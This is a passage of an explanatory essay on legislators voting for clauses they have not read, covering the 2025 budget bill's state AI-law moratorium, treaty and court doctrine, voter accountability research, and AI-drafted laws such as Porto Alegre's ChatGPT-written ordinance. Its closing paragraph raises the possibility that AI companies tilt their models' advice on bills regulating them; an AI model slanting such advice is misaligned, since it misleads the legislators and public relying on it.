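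On 22 January 2026, House leaders used the Senate's own method and attached the repeal to a $1.2 trillion spending package, eight days before funding for many agencies was due to run out. The Senate would have to accept it or risk another shutdown. Roll Call's *Graham outlines demands as clock ticks on spending package* (2026) reports that Speaker Johnson did this partly to calm members who might have voted down the special rule for the package. These members got the text changed by pressuring their leaders before the vote, as Greene might have done in May.

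Graham said on the Senate floor that Johnson had "jammed" the Senate, and he delayed the package for about a day. He relented after Senate leaders promised him later votes on two of his proposals, one about phone records, according to Roll Call's *Senate passes spending package with Homeland Security punt* (2026). The Senate passed the package 71 to 29. Trump signed it on 3 February, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 7148 Signed into Law* (2026), 83 days after the original clause became law.

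### When a treaty contains the mistake

The phone records clause lasted so long because the people it favoured had to consent to its removal. Most mistakes in treaties last for the same reason. Congress can change a statute it regrets by itself, and courts can sometimes interpret an obvious slip sensibly. A government that regrets a treaty clause has to ask its partners to amend it, withdraw from the treaty, or accept the clause.

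Britain's 2020 trade agreement with the European Union contained a reference to Netscape Communicator that nobody defended, but Parliament could not delete it. A harmless error like this may be easy to correct, because the other side loses nothing by agreeing. If a clause instead turns out to favour the other side, its negotiators can ask for something in return for changing it, even if they had noticed the imbalance all along and kept quiet.

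If the AI clause had been a promise to Mexico and Canada in a trade agreement, the 99 senators who voted to remove it could have expressed regret in a nonbinding resolution or rejected the whole agreement. If they had approved the agreement and later allowed states to regulate AI, the United States would have breached it.

The effects of a treaty clause can also take years to appear. Many investment treaties let foreign companies bring claims against a government before private arbitrators. Until a company brings a claim, the clause costs nothing, and legislators have little reason to look at it. Greene learned about the AI clause early enough to act because opponents were already campaigning against it and the bill was unfinished.

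### Why these cases give no rate

All three clauses were short and had little to do with the main purpose of their bills. They were deliberate, not drafting errors, and most of the majority felt unable to reject the bills that contained them.

| Clause | Who raised it | When | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Democrats and state officials, then Greene | Before the House vote; Greene 12 days after it | 40 days from the House vote |
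| Contempt of court | Nygern, at Flood's town hall meeting | 5 days after the House vote | 30 days from the House vote, to the ruling on the Senate's version |
| Phone records | House members, including Scott | Before the House vote | 83 days as law |

Journalists report this kind of clause when somebody finds it and complains, so nobody knows how many others there are. If the budget bill contained 20 clauses that at least one supporter would have rejected, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming a public embarrassment, the expected number of embarrassments would be two. It would also be two if the bill contained four such clauses, each with a 50 per cent chance. Greene's and Flood's admissions are consistent with both possibilities, and with a bill containing hundreds of such clauses on subjects too dull to come up at a town hall.

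Congress probably also repairs its mistakes less often than these cases suggest. State governments of both parties opposed the AI clause, and the phone records clause offered public money to a few politicians. Opponents could explain what was wrong with either clause in a sentence. Congress is less likely to repair a clause that has no organised opponents.

Members' own accounts could be wrong in either direction. After Greene's post, Representative Eric Swalwell told her, with an expletive, that her one job was to read the bill, and Flood's constituents booed him. A member who made the same discovery and saw those reactions might well have said nothing. The two Republicans who reported one, out of the 215 who voted yes, are therefore a minimum. Greene said she did not know whether colleagues had similar concerns.

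Other members may pretend to be surprised. The New York Times noted that House Republicans had often defended votes for giant spending bills by saying that the bills were too big. This excuse lets a member vote with the party and later disown an unpopular part of the bill. In November, some House Republicans who had known about the phone records clause when they voted could still call themselves its victims, because they had not known about it when the Senate wrote it.

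Flood is the more believable of the two who admitted not knowing. He could have said, as Bacon did, that he knew about the section and expected the Senate to remove it, which would have been less embarrassing. Greene's case is harder to judge, because claiming ignorance let her attack the clause without apologising for supporting the rest of the president's bill. But it also invited ridicule, and she repeated her account two days later while chairing a House hearing on AI, saying she had thought she was voting on "taxes, energy, and border security". The summaries that her staff and party leaders gave her before the vote would be better evidence, since they would show whether she missed or ignored a mention of the AI clause or mistakenly trusted people who had left it out.

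## Who can be held responsible for an unread law

Marjorie Taylor Greene and Mike Flood admitted in 2025 that they had voted for clauses they did not know about. No court could have punished them, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits and prosecutions over their votes. Party leaders can discipline members, but their leaders had wanted them to vote yes. That leaves the voters, who can hold members responsible only if they notice what a law does, connect it to how their member voted and vote against that member.

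### Tracing an effect back to a vote

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold called this connection *traceability* in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990). An effect is traceable if a citizen can perceive it, plausibly follow it back to a government action, and see her own representative's part in that action.

Hamel's *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects* compares two New Deal job programmes that differed mainly in how easily people could trace them to the government. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid its workers directly. The Public Works Administration subsidised jobs with private employers, so its workers could credit a company for their wages.

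Costs can be even harder to trace than benefits. If a trade agreement lengthens drug patents, a medicine may cost more years later than it otherwise would, but patients see many high prices. To blame a member of Congress for this one, a patient has to know that a cheaper version would have been on sale by now, that the agreement prevented it, and that her representative voted for the agreement. If three in ten patients get past each step, fewer than three in a hundred get past all of them.

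Voters do not have to do this work alone, however. Arnold argued that legislators also worry about what a future opponent could tell people about a vote. One television advertisement can take a patient through all three steps, if there is a recorded vote and someone has a reason to look it up.

*The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives* reports two survey experiments that tested part of the theory. In them, political elites considered traceability when they judged policies, but prospective voters were indifferent to it. The elites' answers support Arnold's claim that politicians think about blame in advance. The voters' indifference is less informative, because a voter choosing between policies has little reason to care whether she could later blame anyone for them. She might still punish a member once she had traced a harm to that member.

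### How much voters know about votes

The largest body of evidence on whether voters punish members comes from *Congressional Representation*, by Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki. It uses surveys from 2006 to 2018 that asked Americans how their representative had voted on 44 bills and whether they supported those bills. On the average bill, 43 per cent of respondents knew how their representative had voted, 42 per cent were unsure and 19 per cent were wrong, so about twice as many were right as wrong. These published shares add up to 104, so at least one must be slightly off.

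People also acted on what they knew. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki compared constituents of the same representative who had the same party and ideology. The incumbent's share of the vote was about 10 percentage points higher among those who agreed with all of her votes than among those who agreed with half. In a 2018 experiment, they told 2,000 people how their representative had voted on four bills, but picked yes or no at random and corrected the information afterwards. People rated their representative more highly when told she had voted as they would have.

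These effects mostly cancel out across a district, because almost every vote pleases some people and annoys others. If everybody in a district supported a bill, a yes vote would add about 20 points to the representative's margin. With a typical split of 60 to 40, she gains 20 points among supporters and loses 20 among opponents, for a net gain of 4 points. She has some reason to vote with the majority, but she will rarely lose her seat over one unpopular vote.

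The results are reassuring about prominent votes on bills with a clear purpose. All 44 bills had come up for a floor vote and appeared on press lists of key votes. The surveys summarized what each bill did in a sentence or two before asking for an opinion. They did not ask about a clause on page 278 of a tax bill, and voters are unlikely to know more about such a clause than the members who missed it.

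Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki also looked for signs that voters reacted more strongly when a representative's vote was decisive, and found none. If that holds generally, voters punish a member no more for a vote like Greene's when the result is 215–214 than when it is a landslide.

Voters know much less about members' other work. *Do Constituents Know (or Care) about the Lawmaking Effectiveness of their Representatives?* (Butler, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2015 survey that asked 1,035 people how good their representative was at passing laws. Most could not tell highly effective members from ineffective ones and rated their own as average. Election results fit this. Over four decades, re-elected House members who scored above their party's median for effectiveness won 70.3 per cent of the vote on average, and those below it 69.6 per cent. But when the researchers told people how effective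 their representative was, approval rose for effective members and fell for ineffective ones, even among supporters of the member's own party.

Voters therefore often have to get the information they lack from the member herself, who chooses what to tell them. *Credit Claiming and Accountability* (2025) argues that legislators publicise their achievements relentlessly because most people would not otherwise connect a policy to their own representative. Butler and colleagues cite research showing that members can gain credit for federal spending in which they played no significant part.

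Whether members read bills is even harder for voters to observe, and many assume that they do. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Want Roll Calls for Bills in Congress* (2022) describes a June 2022 poll of 1,000 likely voters, in which 47 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that their representative read every bill before voting and 40 per cent thought it unlikely. Hardly any of the insiders Jones interviewed would have agreed with the 47 per cent. The answers partly reflected feelings about the president's party, which then controlled Congress. Among Joe Biden's strongest supporters, 65 per cent thought their representative read every bill, compared with 35 per cent of his strongest opponents.

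In the same poll, 81 per cent said that members should have to read every word of a bill before voting on it. This suggests that members who make admissions like Flood's have broken a rule most voters believe in. But it is easy to say yes to a pollster, and the pollsters did not ask whether anyone would vote against a member for not reading a bill.

### Votes cast close to an election

How members vote as elections approach is another way to judge whether they fear the voters. Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi (2014), in *Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms*, studied 29 House and Senate votes on trade bills between 1973 and 2005, including votes to grant fast track. Because a third of the Senate faces election every two years, each vote included some senators who were close to an election and others who were years away from one. Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 10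 percentage points less likely to support freer trade than those in their first four years. In her first term, Hillary Clinton voted for four trade bills in the first four years and against two in the last two years.

The pattern held when the researchers compared senators voting on the same bill, which suggests that it was not just a result of Clinton disliking the later bills. It disappeared among senators who were retiring or had won their last election by more than 60 points. This points to fear of losing as the cause, although such safe senators made up only about 5 per cent of the sample.

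So trade votes do seem traceable enough to frighten senators, but the fear did not necessarily make them better representatives. Conconi and colleagues found that even senators from export-dependent states, where most voters should have gained from freer trade, turned against it near an election. A plausible reason is that a worker whose factory closes can see her loss and connect it to a trade deal, while a shopper who saves a little on each purchase probably can't. Senators also seem to expect voters to forget, since otherwise the timing of the next election would make no difference. If a clause first does harm seven years after the vote, the harm will come after the next election for every senator who voted on it.

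Evidence from state legislatures is less encouraging about elections. In 23 states, citizens can collect signatures to force a referendum on a law the legislature has just passed, so voters decide on the same text as their representatives. *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?* (Matsusaka 2025) compares the two results for 33 laws in 10 states. Legislators agreed with the majority in their districts in 66 per cent of 4,192 individual votes, compared with the 50 per cent expected from voting at random. The figure for all laws is probably higher, because people only collect signatures against laws they dislike.

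When a legislator's ideology conflicted with her district's opinion, she followed her ideology 72 per cent of the time. Matsusaka found no reliable sign that legislators followed their districts more closely when they held competitive seats, could run again or attracted more media attention. He concludes that elections work mostly by selection, in which voters choose somebody whose views resemble theirs and she then votes according to her own.

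The two studies are compatible. Trade is an issue on which a few people lose a lot and remember it, and the Senate's six-year terms make the timing easy to see. Many of the laws Matsusaka studied were obscure by comparison, such as one on hunting wolves from aircraft in Alaska. If elections work mainly through selection, a member's supporters lose little when she doesn't read a law, because following her party's cues will usually lead her to vote as they would want. This protection fails for clauses that do not fit the party's usual ideology, such as the ban on state AI laws.

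### Claiming part of a bundle

An omnibus bill lets a member choose which of its effects to be known for. Suppose a bill contains a tax cut that 60 per cent of her district supports and a clause on the courts that 80 per cent opposes. If voters react to each clause as strongly as they reacted to whole bills in Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's data, how much a yes vote helps or hurts her depends on which clauses they hear about.

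| What voters hear about | Change in her margin from voting yes |
|---|---|
| Only the tax cut | +4 points |
| Both | –8 |
| Only the courts clause | –12 |

She will advertise the tax cut, and an opponent who has read the bill will advertise the courts clause. She can then say that she didn't know about the clause, expected the Senate to remove it, or thought the rest of the bill was too important to lose. Some of these excuses are true. Nebraska's members and the House Republicans who voted to end the 2025 shutdown used all three between them. If her excuse wins back more than 8 of the 12 points, she still gains by voting yes.

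Separate votes would let a legislator support the tax cut and oppose the courts clause instead of having to accept or reject both, and voters could check each vote. The Senate's 99–1 vote on the AI clause put every senator on record on that one subject.

Under fast track, an implementing bill covers a single agreement, and the vote usually gets plenty of publicity. Unless leaders withdraw the procedure, no procedural manoeuvre can decide the matter out of public view. A voter who thinks an agreement closed her factory needs to look up only one vote. Senators' behaviour near elections suggests that they expect voters to do this.

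The records are incomplete, though. Conconi and colleagues left out the agreements with Israel and Bahrain because at least one chamber had approved each by voice vote, which doesn't show how individuals voted. The same is true of the Jordan agreement. In the Rasmussen poll, 89 per cent of voters wanted recorded votes on every bill that passes. The poll concerned a 2022 bill to require them in the House. Greene, who sponsored the bill, said that constituents had a right to know how their representatives voted.

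A single vote also shows little about which parts of the agreement a member supports. Because members cannot offer amendments, nobody learns which of them would have removed the patent clause. Members can truthfully say that they had to take the agreement or leave it. To answer that excuse, a voter would have to look at the vote that granted fast track, often years earlier, when the agreement might not yet have existed.

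### What the courts count as an act of Congress

Judges do not ask whether members read a law. They do not even ask whether both chambers passed the words that the president signed.

The leading case is *Marshall Field v. Clark* (1892), in which a Chicago department store and other importers challenged duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the signed version omitted a section on tobacco taxes that both houses had passed, so the act in force was not the one Congress had approved. The Supreme Court refused to investigate the claim. Once the presiding officers of both houses have signed the final copy, known as the *enrolled bill*, and the president has approved it, courts accept that text as what Congress passed. The justices thought laws would become dangerously uncertain if anyone could attack them by searching the houses' journals for discrepancies.

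The *enrolled-bill rule* still protects laws affected by clerical mistakes. Because of a clerk's error, the House voted on a version of a budget act that allowed 36 months of Medicare payments for certain rented medical equipment. The Senate had passed a version allowing 13 months, and the president signed the 13-month version in 2006. A federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the act in 2007, relying on the 1892 case.

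The rule makes sense because people who rely on a statute need to know that it is valid. But it settles legal responsibility by treating Congress as a single author who knows what it signed. Under the rule, even a clause that one house never approved can be law, so a clause that members approved without reading can be law too.

Courts have more freedom when they interpret a text, and they sometimes use it to repair careless drafting. The health care law of 2010 offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". In 34 states, the federal government ran the exchange because the state had not set one up. Read literally, the phrase denied credits to people in those states, and their insurance markets might have collapsed without the credits.

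In *King v. Burwell* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the credits were available everywhere. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law contained "more than a few examples of inartful drafting", including three sections numbered 1563. He blamed the drafting of key parts in private and a procedure that limited debate and amendments. He also recalled a cartoon in which a senator says a bill is too complicated to understand, so they will have to pass it to find out what it means.

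Roberts argued that Congress had passed the law to improve insurance markets, not to destroy them, and that the phrase had to fit the rest of the act. The challengers argued that Congress had chosen the phrase deliberately to push states into setting up exchanges. In dissent, Antonin Scalia accused the majority of rewriting the statute. He thought this encouraged "congressional lassitude", and that the people should hold Congress to account if it drafted its laws badly.

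Scalia was right that a repair by judges hides the mistake from voters. If the subsidies had stopped, millions of people would have noticed, and Congress would have had to vote on whether to restore them. But many of the members who passed the act in 2010 had left by 2015, and the people who lost their insurance would have suffered for those members' mistake. Opponents of the law controlled both chambers by then and might well have refused to fix it. Judges can make such repairs only when the rest of the law makes clear what Congress wanted. The clause on state AI laws was worded as intended, so if the Senate had passed it, no court could have treated Greene's surprise as a reason to read it differently.

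### Why a state cannot plead that its parliament misunderstood

Treaty law is stricter, because the other side is entitled to rely on the agreement. Under article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty. The United States has signed but never ratified the convention, though it accepts much of it as a statement of existing international law.

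Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state argue that its consent was invalid because it broke the state's own rules about who may conclude treaties. The violation must have been "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith, and must have concerned a rule of fundamental importance. In a 2002 International Court of Justice case, Nigeria argued that its former head of state had signed a maritime boundary agreement with Cameroon without the approval its constitution required. The court rejected this argument, noting that states have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional arrangements. If a missing approval did not release Nigeria, a state whose legislature properly approved a treaty without reading it would have a much weaker argument.

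Under Article 48, a state can escape a treaty if it consented because of a mistake about a fact or situation that was essential to its decision. A legislature that misunderstands what a clause will do has usually made a mistake about the treaty's meaning or effects, not about such a fact. The article also excludes a state that contributed to the error or had warning of it. The court had already applied this idea in 1962, when Thailand claimed that a map wrongly placed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. Thailand, then called Siam, had received the map in 1908 and raised no objection for decades. The court held that a party cannot plead an error it could have avoided.

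Any parliament that had the text could have avoided its mistake by reading it. A government can cancel its consent to a treaty if the other side deceived it or bribed its negotiator, but a partner that only kept quiet about a clause in its favour has probably done neither. International law holds the state as a whole responsible and leaves it to decide internally whom to blame.

### The duty to read

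Courts and treaty partners do not ask whether legislators understood a text, so any duty to read it has to come from the legislature's own standards. In *A read-the-bill rule for Congress* (2011), the legal scholar Hanah Metchis Volokh argues that members who have not had time to read a bill should vote no or not vote. She proposes this as a norm that members adopt for themselves, not as a law.

She starts with the climate bill that the House passed by 219 votes to 212 on Friday, 26 June 2009. On Monday of that week, Democratic leaders replaced the committee's 1,000-page text with a 1,200-page one. At 3 a.m. on Friday they added 300 pages of amendments, and the House voted later that day. No complete copy of the bill existed when members voted, and the version some of them had seen still contained blank "placeholders", including one for the regulation of climate derivatives. The House clerk's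 office had to put the draft and the amendments side by side.

Volokh distinguishes making policy from making law. A member can learn a bill's purpose from a briefing, but the public has to obey its wording, and a member who doesn't know the wording doesn't know what the law will be. She accepts that reading alone is not enough, and quotes John Conyers asking what good it does without "two days and two lawyers" to explain the text. She argues that members need to know both the policy and the text, and that drafters should write bills in language members can follow.

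If even a few members had followed her rule, they would have gained power over the timetable. The climate bill would have failed, 215 to 216, if four of its supporters had voted no because they had not seen a full copy. Leaders who expected that would have had a strong reason to finish the text earlier.

Jones thinks the rule would make laws worse. Members have different backgrounds and interests, and a member who knows farming would have to spend time on immigration bills she doesn't understand instead of the farm bills she does. He also points out that neither the Constitution nor the rules of either house have ever required members to read bills. Jefferson's Manual, the guide to procedure that Thomas Jefferson wrote for the Senate, doesn't mention this duty either.

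Jefferson's manual for the Senate required the clerk to read every bill aloud in full twice, according to the findings of a bill in the U.S. Congress of 2023–24. The third reading could be of the title only, because every senator by then had a printed copy. Several state and foreign constitutions still require three readings, as *The Constitutional Law of Congressional Procedure* notes, although the US Constitution does not. Senators in 1801 could have stopped listening, but they would have had the whole text in front of them before the vote.

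*Should Lawmakers, Um, Read the Laws They're Voting On?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that making law is a member's primary task and she can't leave it to experts. But critics of a duty to read bills find many awkward cases. Another post on the blog asks whether a member who has promised to oppose every tax increase must read all of a bill that contains one, and whether anybody needs to read hundreds of pages that no one opposes. Voting no isn't neutral either, because it keeps the existing law, which the member may not have read.

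The duty is also impossible to enforce without something like an exam. Jones mentions a draft bill, published on a website for state legislatures, that would make legislators swear they had read, knew and understood each bill. A member relying on a good summary could swear this sincerely and be wrong, which is the kind of over-confidence that worried the Scottish drafter.

In the blog post *Irrational expectations*, the law professor Levinson (2010) withdrew his earlier criticism of members who can't explain some subsection of a long bill when a constituent asks. A reader replied that members often can't read the bill because they don't have it, and neither do their staff or the thousands of constituents who might search it for problems. This is a problem for Jones's defence of unread votes, which relies on specialists reading the text and passing on what they find. On the day of the climate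 vote, the specialists didn't have a complete text either.

Jones and Volokh disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jones sees merit in several of Volokh's supporting proposals, including giving members a marked-up copy that shows what a bill would change. He also quotes the judge Hans Linde, who wrote in 1976 that nobody should vote on final passage without having read "even a summary of the bill". A member who read only a summary would usually satisfy Jones but never Volokh. They disagree mainly over whether a well-chosen adviser can take over a member's responsibility for the wording.

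### Delegation or abdication

In *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), a book about how Congress delegates spending decisions, Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins argue that Congress can delegate a task without giving up control of it. They were responding to the common criticism that Congress has abdicated, meaning that it has given power away and lost control over how others use it. People who delegate can limit what the agent may do, choose an agent who shares their aims, require reports, and give somebody else the power to check or block the work. If these controls work, the results will be roughly what the people who delegated wanted, even if they never looked at the details.

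Failing to read a bill is, on its own, poor evidence of abdication. A member who relies on a committee chair has delegated the reading if she would learn quickly that he had misled her. She has abdicated if she has no alternative to relying on him and nothing happens to him when he leaves something out. Fast track provides several controls of this kind, but mainly to the revenue committees. A senator outside those committees has delegated the reading only if she can trust them.

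A voter can reasonably excuse a member who missed a clause because an adviser with a good record slipped once, but has less reason to excuse one who keeps using an adviser who has misled him. To judge this, voters would need to know whose advice the member took, and no official record shows it. Jones wants the cues members rely on to get more scrutiny, and outsiders could scrutinise them more easily if members had to publish, before each major vote, the summary they relied on.

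Sampling what members approve would give better evidence on whether they have lost control. Researchers could draw 200 clauses at random from long bills that Congress recently passed, describe each one accurately without naming the bill, and ask members who voted yes whether they would have accepted it. Because a member may knowingly accept a clause she dislikes to get one she wants, as Bacon did, researchers would need to count only the clauses that members disliked and did not know about. If these came to 2 out of 200, the advisers would be doing their job and Jones would have the better argument. If they came to 20, many members would be approving laws that neither they nor anyone they trusted had checked.

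Even a high rate would not prove that Volokh's remedy works. Researchers would also have to ask members who read those bills, and see whether they caught more of the unwanted clauses than colleagues who relied on summaries. Members who read a bill tend to be more interested in it already, so a fair test would assign the reading at random, perhaps among new members of a state legislature who volunteered. It would also have to measure whether their other work suffered, such as their amendments in their own fields. If members who read everything caught a few more bad clauses but wrote noticeably worse laws on subjects they knew, Jones's objection would hold, even though he had trusted cues too much.

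## When the unread text was drafted by AI

Volokh and Jones disagree about whether legislators must read bills themselves, but both assume that the bills are written by people. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance without knowing that its sponsor had got the text from ChatGPT. Since then, some legislators and government agencies have openly used AI to draft texts and to summarise them for the people who approve them.

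### An ordinance on stolen water meters

Ramiro Rosário, one of Porto Alegre's 36 councillors, wanted to stop the city's water department from charging residents to replace stolen meters. In June 2023 he gave ChatGPT a 49-word request for a municipal law, originating with the council and not the executive, that would ban the charge (Jeantet and Savarese, 2023, *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, Associated Press). About 15 seconds later he had eight articles and a statement of reasons, according to the South China Morning Post's *City officials in Brazil voted to pass bill that was secretly written*.

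The draft went well beyond the request. It required residents to report the theft, gave the department 30 days to replace the meter, and waived water bills for the time without a meter if the department missed that deadline. Rosário had not thought of the waiver and did not know where the 30 days had come from, according to To Vima's *The City That's Trying to Replace Politicians With Computers*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story. He liked the waiver and kept it. The draft also let the department charge residents whose negligence had led to the theft, which weakened the protection he had asked for. News reports on the ordinance focused on the waiver and mostly left out this exception.

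Jeantet and Savarese wrote that Rosário presented the bill to his colleagues without changing it. His office submitted ChatGPT's text unaltered, but the council's staff then rewrote it. A file on the website of the council, the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre, shows the two versions side by side. Staff first noticed that the statement of reasons was unfinished, because that version of ChatGPT limited the length of its answers. Rosário had missed this until they told him, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT*. He had apparently not read his own bill to the end, or not carefully. His office went back to ChatGPT for a complete version.

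The staff then made the free-standing law a new article of the city's 1987 law on water and sewerage. They replaced the property's "owner" with the "user of the service", which would also protect a tenant, and deleted an article that let the department write further rules. Several committees then examined the bill, according to The Brasilians' *Porto Alegre Passes Law 100% Written by ChatGPT*, but they did not change its wording. Apart from punctuation and a drafting mark, the operative text of the filed bill, Rosário's *Projeto de Lei Complementar* (2023), matches that of the Câmara Municipal de Porto Alegre's *Redação Final* (2023), the final version that five councillors signed in October.

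The council approved the ordinance unanimously, the mayor signed it, and it took effect on 23 November. Six days later Rosário announced on social media that ChatGPT had written it. He told Jeantet and Savarese that if he had said so earlier, the bill "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote". He thought residents should not lose a good law because AI had written it. He also wanted to start a debate about AI, and had picked a dull subject because he expected the bill to pass easily.

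Some councillors felt that he had tricked them, and one, João Bosco Vaz, called for the city to revoke the law. Hamilton Sossmeier, the council president, said that nothing prohibited AI drafting, but he called the case a "dangerous precedent" because more complex laws might follow. By the next day he had changed his mind and predicted that the practice would spread.

The Porto Alegre case shows that a text can pass through drafting staff, committees, a full vote and a mayor's approval without anyone discovering who wrote it. But no rule required any of these people to ask, and the staff did catch the unfinished text. The case is much weaker evidence about unread laws, because the ordinance has fewer than 200 words and every councillor could have read it in about a minute. It was also harmless, and its sponsor was available to defend it. The case doesn't show whether a council would catch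 a harmful clause in a long AI-drafted text.

Rosário argued that councillors often copy another city's law, and that ChatGPT does much the same with laws it has found on the internet. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks legislators should write their own bills. But a councillor who copies a law knows which city it came from and can find out how it worked there, which Rosário could not do for the 30-day limit.

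### AI in legislatures and agencies

Other legislators have been more open about using AI. The American congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution in 2023 that he said was the first federal legislation written by AI. Barry Finegold, a Massachusetts state senator, used ChatGPT to draft a bill regulating AI models, and said it got him 70 per cent of the way. Finegold thinks legislators should always disclose such help.

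In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws*, McQue reports that no regulations limit the use of AI to draft laws or require a human drafter. Several companies now sell AI tools for writing and analysing laws. As governor of Virginia, Glenn Youngkin ordered all state agencies to use Vulcan Technologies' tool to help cut regulation by a third. It is hard to tell how widely governments use these tools. McQue names two other users of Vulcan's product, including the US Department of Education, but in a comment below the article the company's chief executive denied that Vulcan worked with either.

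Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she uses AI to condense long bills into a few sentences, which she shows to colleagues whose support she wants. Those colleagues are then taking a cue from a summary that AI wrote and a sponsor selected, though it is no more partial than one she might have written herself. Vermont legislators have no paid staff, so the alternative may be no summary at all. Priestley says she has another person check her work, but doesn't know how many of her colleagues do the same.

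ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's AI model. The story, which Undark reprinted as *Transportation Department Plans to Use AI to Write Regulations* (2026), drew on department records and interviews with six employees. Ascher (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that officials seem to believe AI can do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel told staff that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published, according to Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*. Some employees objected that mistakes in transport rules can injure or kill people.

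Congress does not vote on most agency rules before they take effect. Agencies must consider public comments, but law professor Ryan Calo told McQue he worries about AI-generated comments burying the real ones.

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to track the daily effects of laws and suggest changes, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* reports that the government also intends to draft new laws with AI and hopes to produce legislation up to 70 per cent faster. A government white paper repeated the idea in January 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* still described it as a vision. In June the government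 announced a new federal authority for AI and data that will absorb its current AI office, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026).

None of these announcements shows how many laws AI has drafted in the UAE. Al Ahdal, writing for a law firm, says AI would produce first drafts and people would make the final decisions. Even if the plan succeeds, it will be a poor guide to how elected legislatures handle AI drafts, because the partly elected Federal National Council mainly advises the government.

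### Longer laws and smaller clauses

Sanders and Schneier (2025) argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI will make legislation more detailed, because legislators already want more detail than their staff can write. When one party controls Congress and the other the presidency, Congress has reason to leave officials little discretion. They cite a study finding that significant laws passed under divided government between 1993 and 2014 were 65 per cent more complex than similar laws passed under unified government. In 2024 the Supreme Court overturned the *Chevron* doctrine, which had given agencies broad freedom to interpret vague statutes, so Congress now has to spell out more.

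AI could cheaply supply the detail in bills. Sanders and Schneier estimate that one tool might help a legislator's office as much as several extra employees. The legislatures with the fewest resources might gain the most, since research the two describe found that these legislatures copied the most text from other states and lobbyists. An AI draft could let a part-time legislator avoid relying on a lobbyist's text, though lobbyists can use AI too.

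In 2023 Sanders and Schneier had warned that lobbyists would use AI to write small changes to the law that legislators would struggle to detect but that would be worth a lot to a client, and would slip them into large must-pass bills, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. By 2025 they thought the risks of AI-written law were "not dramatically different from what we endure today". The two claims can both be true if AI lets lobbyists do what they already did, but faster. A clause that was not worth a week of a lawyer's time may be worth drafting if it takes an hour, so legislators might face many more of them.

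*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. As AI takes over that work, formal controls like voting may survive but have much less effect. At the Transportation Department, for example, employees who write rules can object, leak a plan to journalists or refuse to draft something they think dangerous. If AI does 80 to 90 per cent of the drafting, a future administration may need fewer of them.

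AI could also strengthen legislatures against the executive. Sanders and Schneier expect this because a Congress that can write detailed laws doesn't have to leave the details to agencies. The effect on any legislature would depend on who controls the tools and whether members can get independent help.

### Fast track with an AI drafter

Congress last voted on a fast-track bill in January 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT came out, so nobody has seen how the procedure works with an AI-drafted agreement. The table gives the most likely effects, based on how each safeguard works now.

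| Safeguard | If AI drafts the agreement | If members also rely on AI summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives set in advance | Survives, and could become stricter | Weaker, unless someone checks the text itself |
| Consultation during drafting | Survives if negotiators still need committee support | Weaker for members outside the committees |
| Rival readers | Survives if they have enough time | Much weaker if they use the same AI model |
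| Advisers with their own stake | Survives | Survives only if the advisers have studied the text |
| A named negotiator | Survives, but may be less able to explain the wording | Same, and may blame the summary too |
| Repeal | Legally unchanged | Legally unchanged, but members may find faults later |

Congress could make negotiating objectives more useful by replacing the loose goals of the 2015 act with a much longer and more precise list, and using different software to test each AI draft against it. But the list would cover only what its writers thought of. Rosário didn't mention negligence in his request, so the exception might have passed a simple check even though it worked against his purpose. Congress would also have to decide in advance which goals to give up if a trading partner refused them.

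Consultation depends more on whether the drafter needs the committees' votes than on how long drafting takes. The revenue committees could still withdraw the fast track or refuse to recommend a bill, whoever wrote it. Faster drafting might help them, because negotiators could show them several versions of a clause overnight. But it also makes it easier to finish a text before consulting anybody. Rosário said he had asked the water department for help and never heard back, yet his draft gave the department a 30-day deadline.

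Unlike a city ordinance, a trade agreement has opposing negotiators who look for clauses that would hurt their own country. But they have no reason to protect American patients from a longer drug patent, and both sides can miss the same error, as Brexit negotiators did with the clause that described Netscape as modern software.

Domestic opponents would have to do the rest of the reading, and AI could leave them with less time for each text. A coalition with 1,000 hours a year can spend 50 hours on each of 20 agreements or regulations. If AI helped governments produce 200, the coalition would have five hours for each. Fast track requires the text to be public for 60 days before signing, but that would help the coalition only if it had enough hours to read the text.

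AI drafting would also leave the problem of advisers with a stake in the law. An AI model has no livelihood to protect, unlike the farmers who backed the World Trade Organization in 1994, but the company that made it may have interests in the law. Priestley worries that AI companies could tilt their models' advice on bills that regulate them. She was surprised when a model she asked about the dangers of AI gave her evidence that the technology was risky. That is reassuring about crude bias, but a model could discuss risks frankly and still favour one wording of a liability clause.

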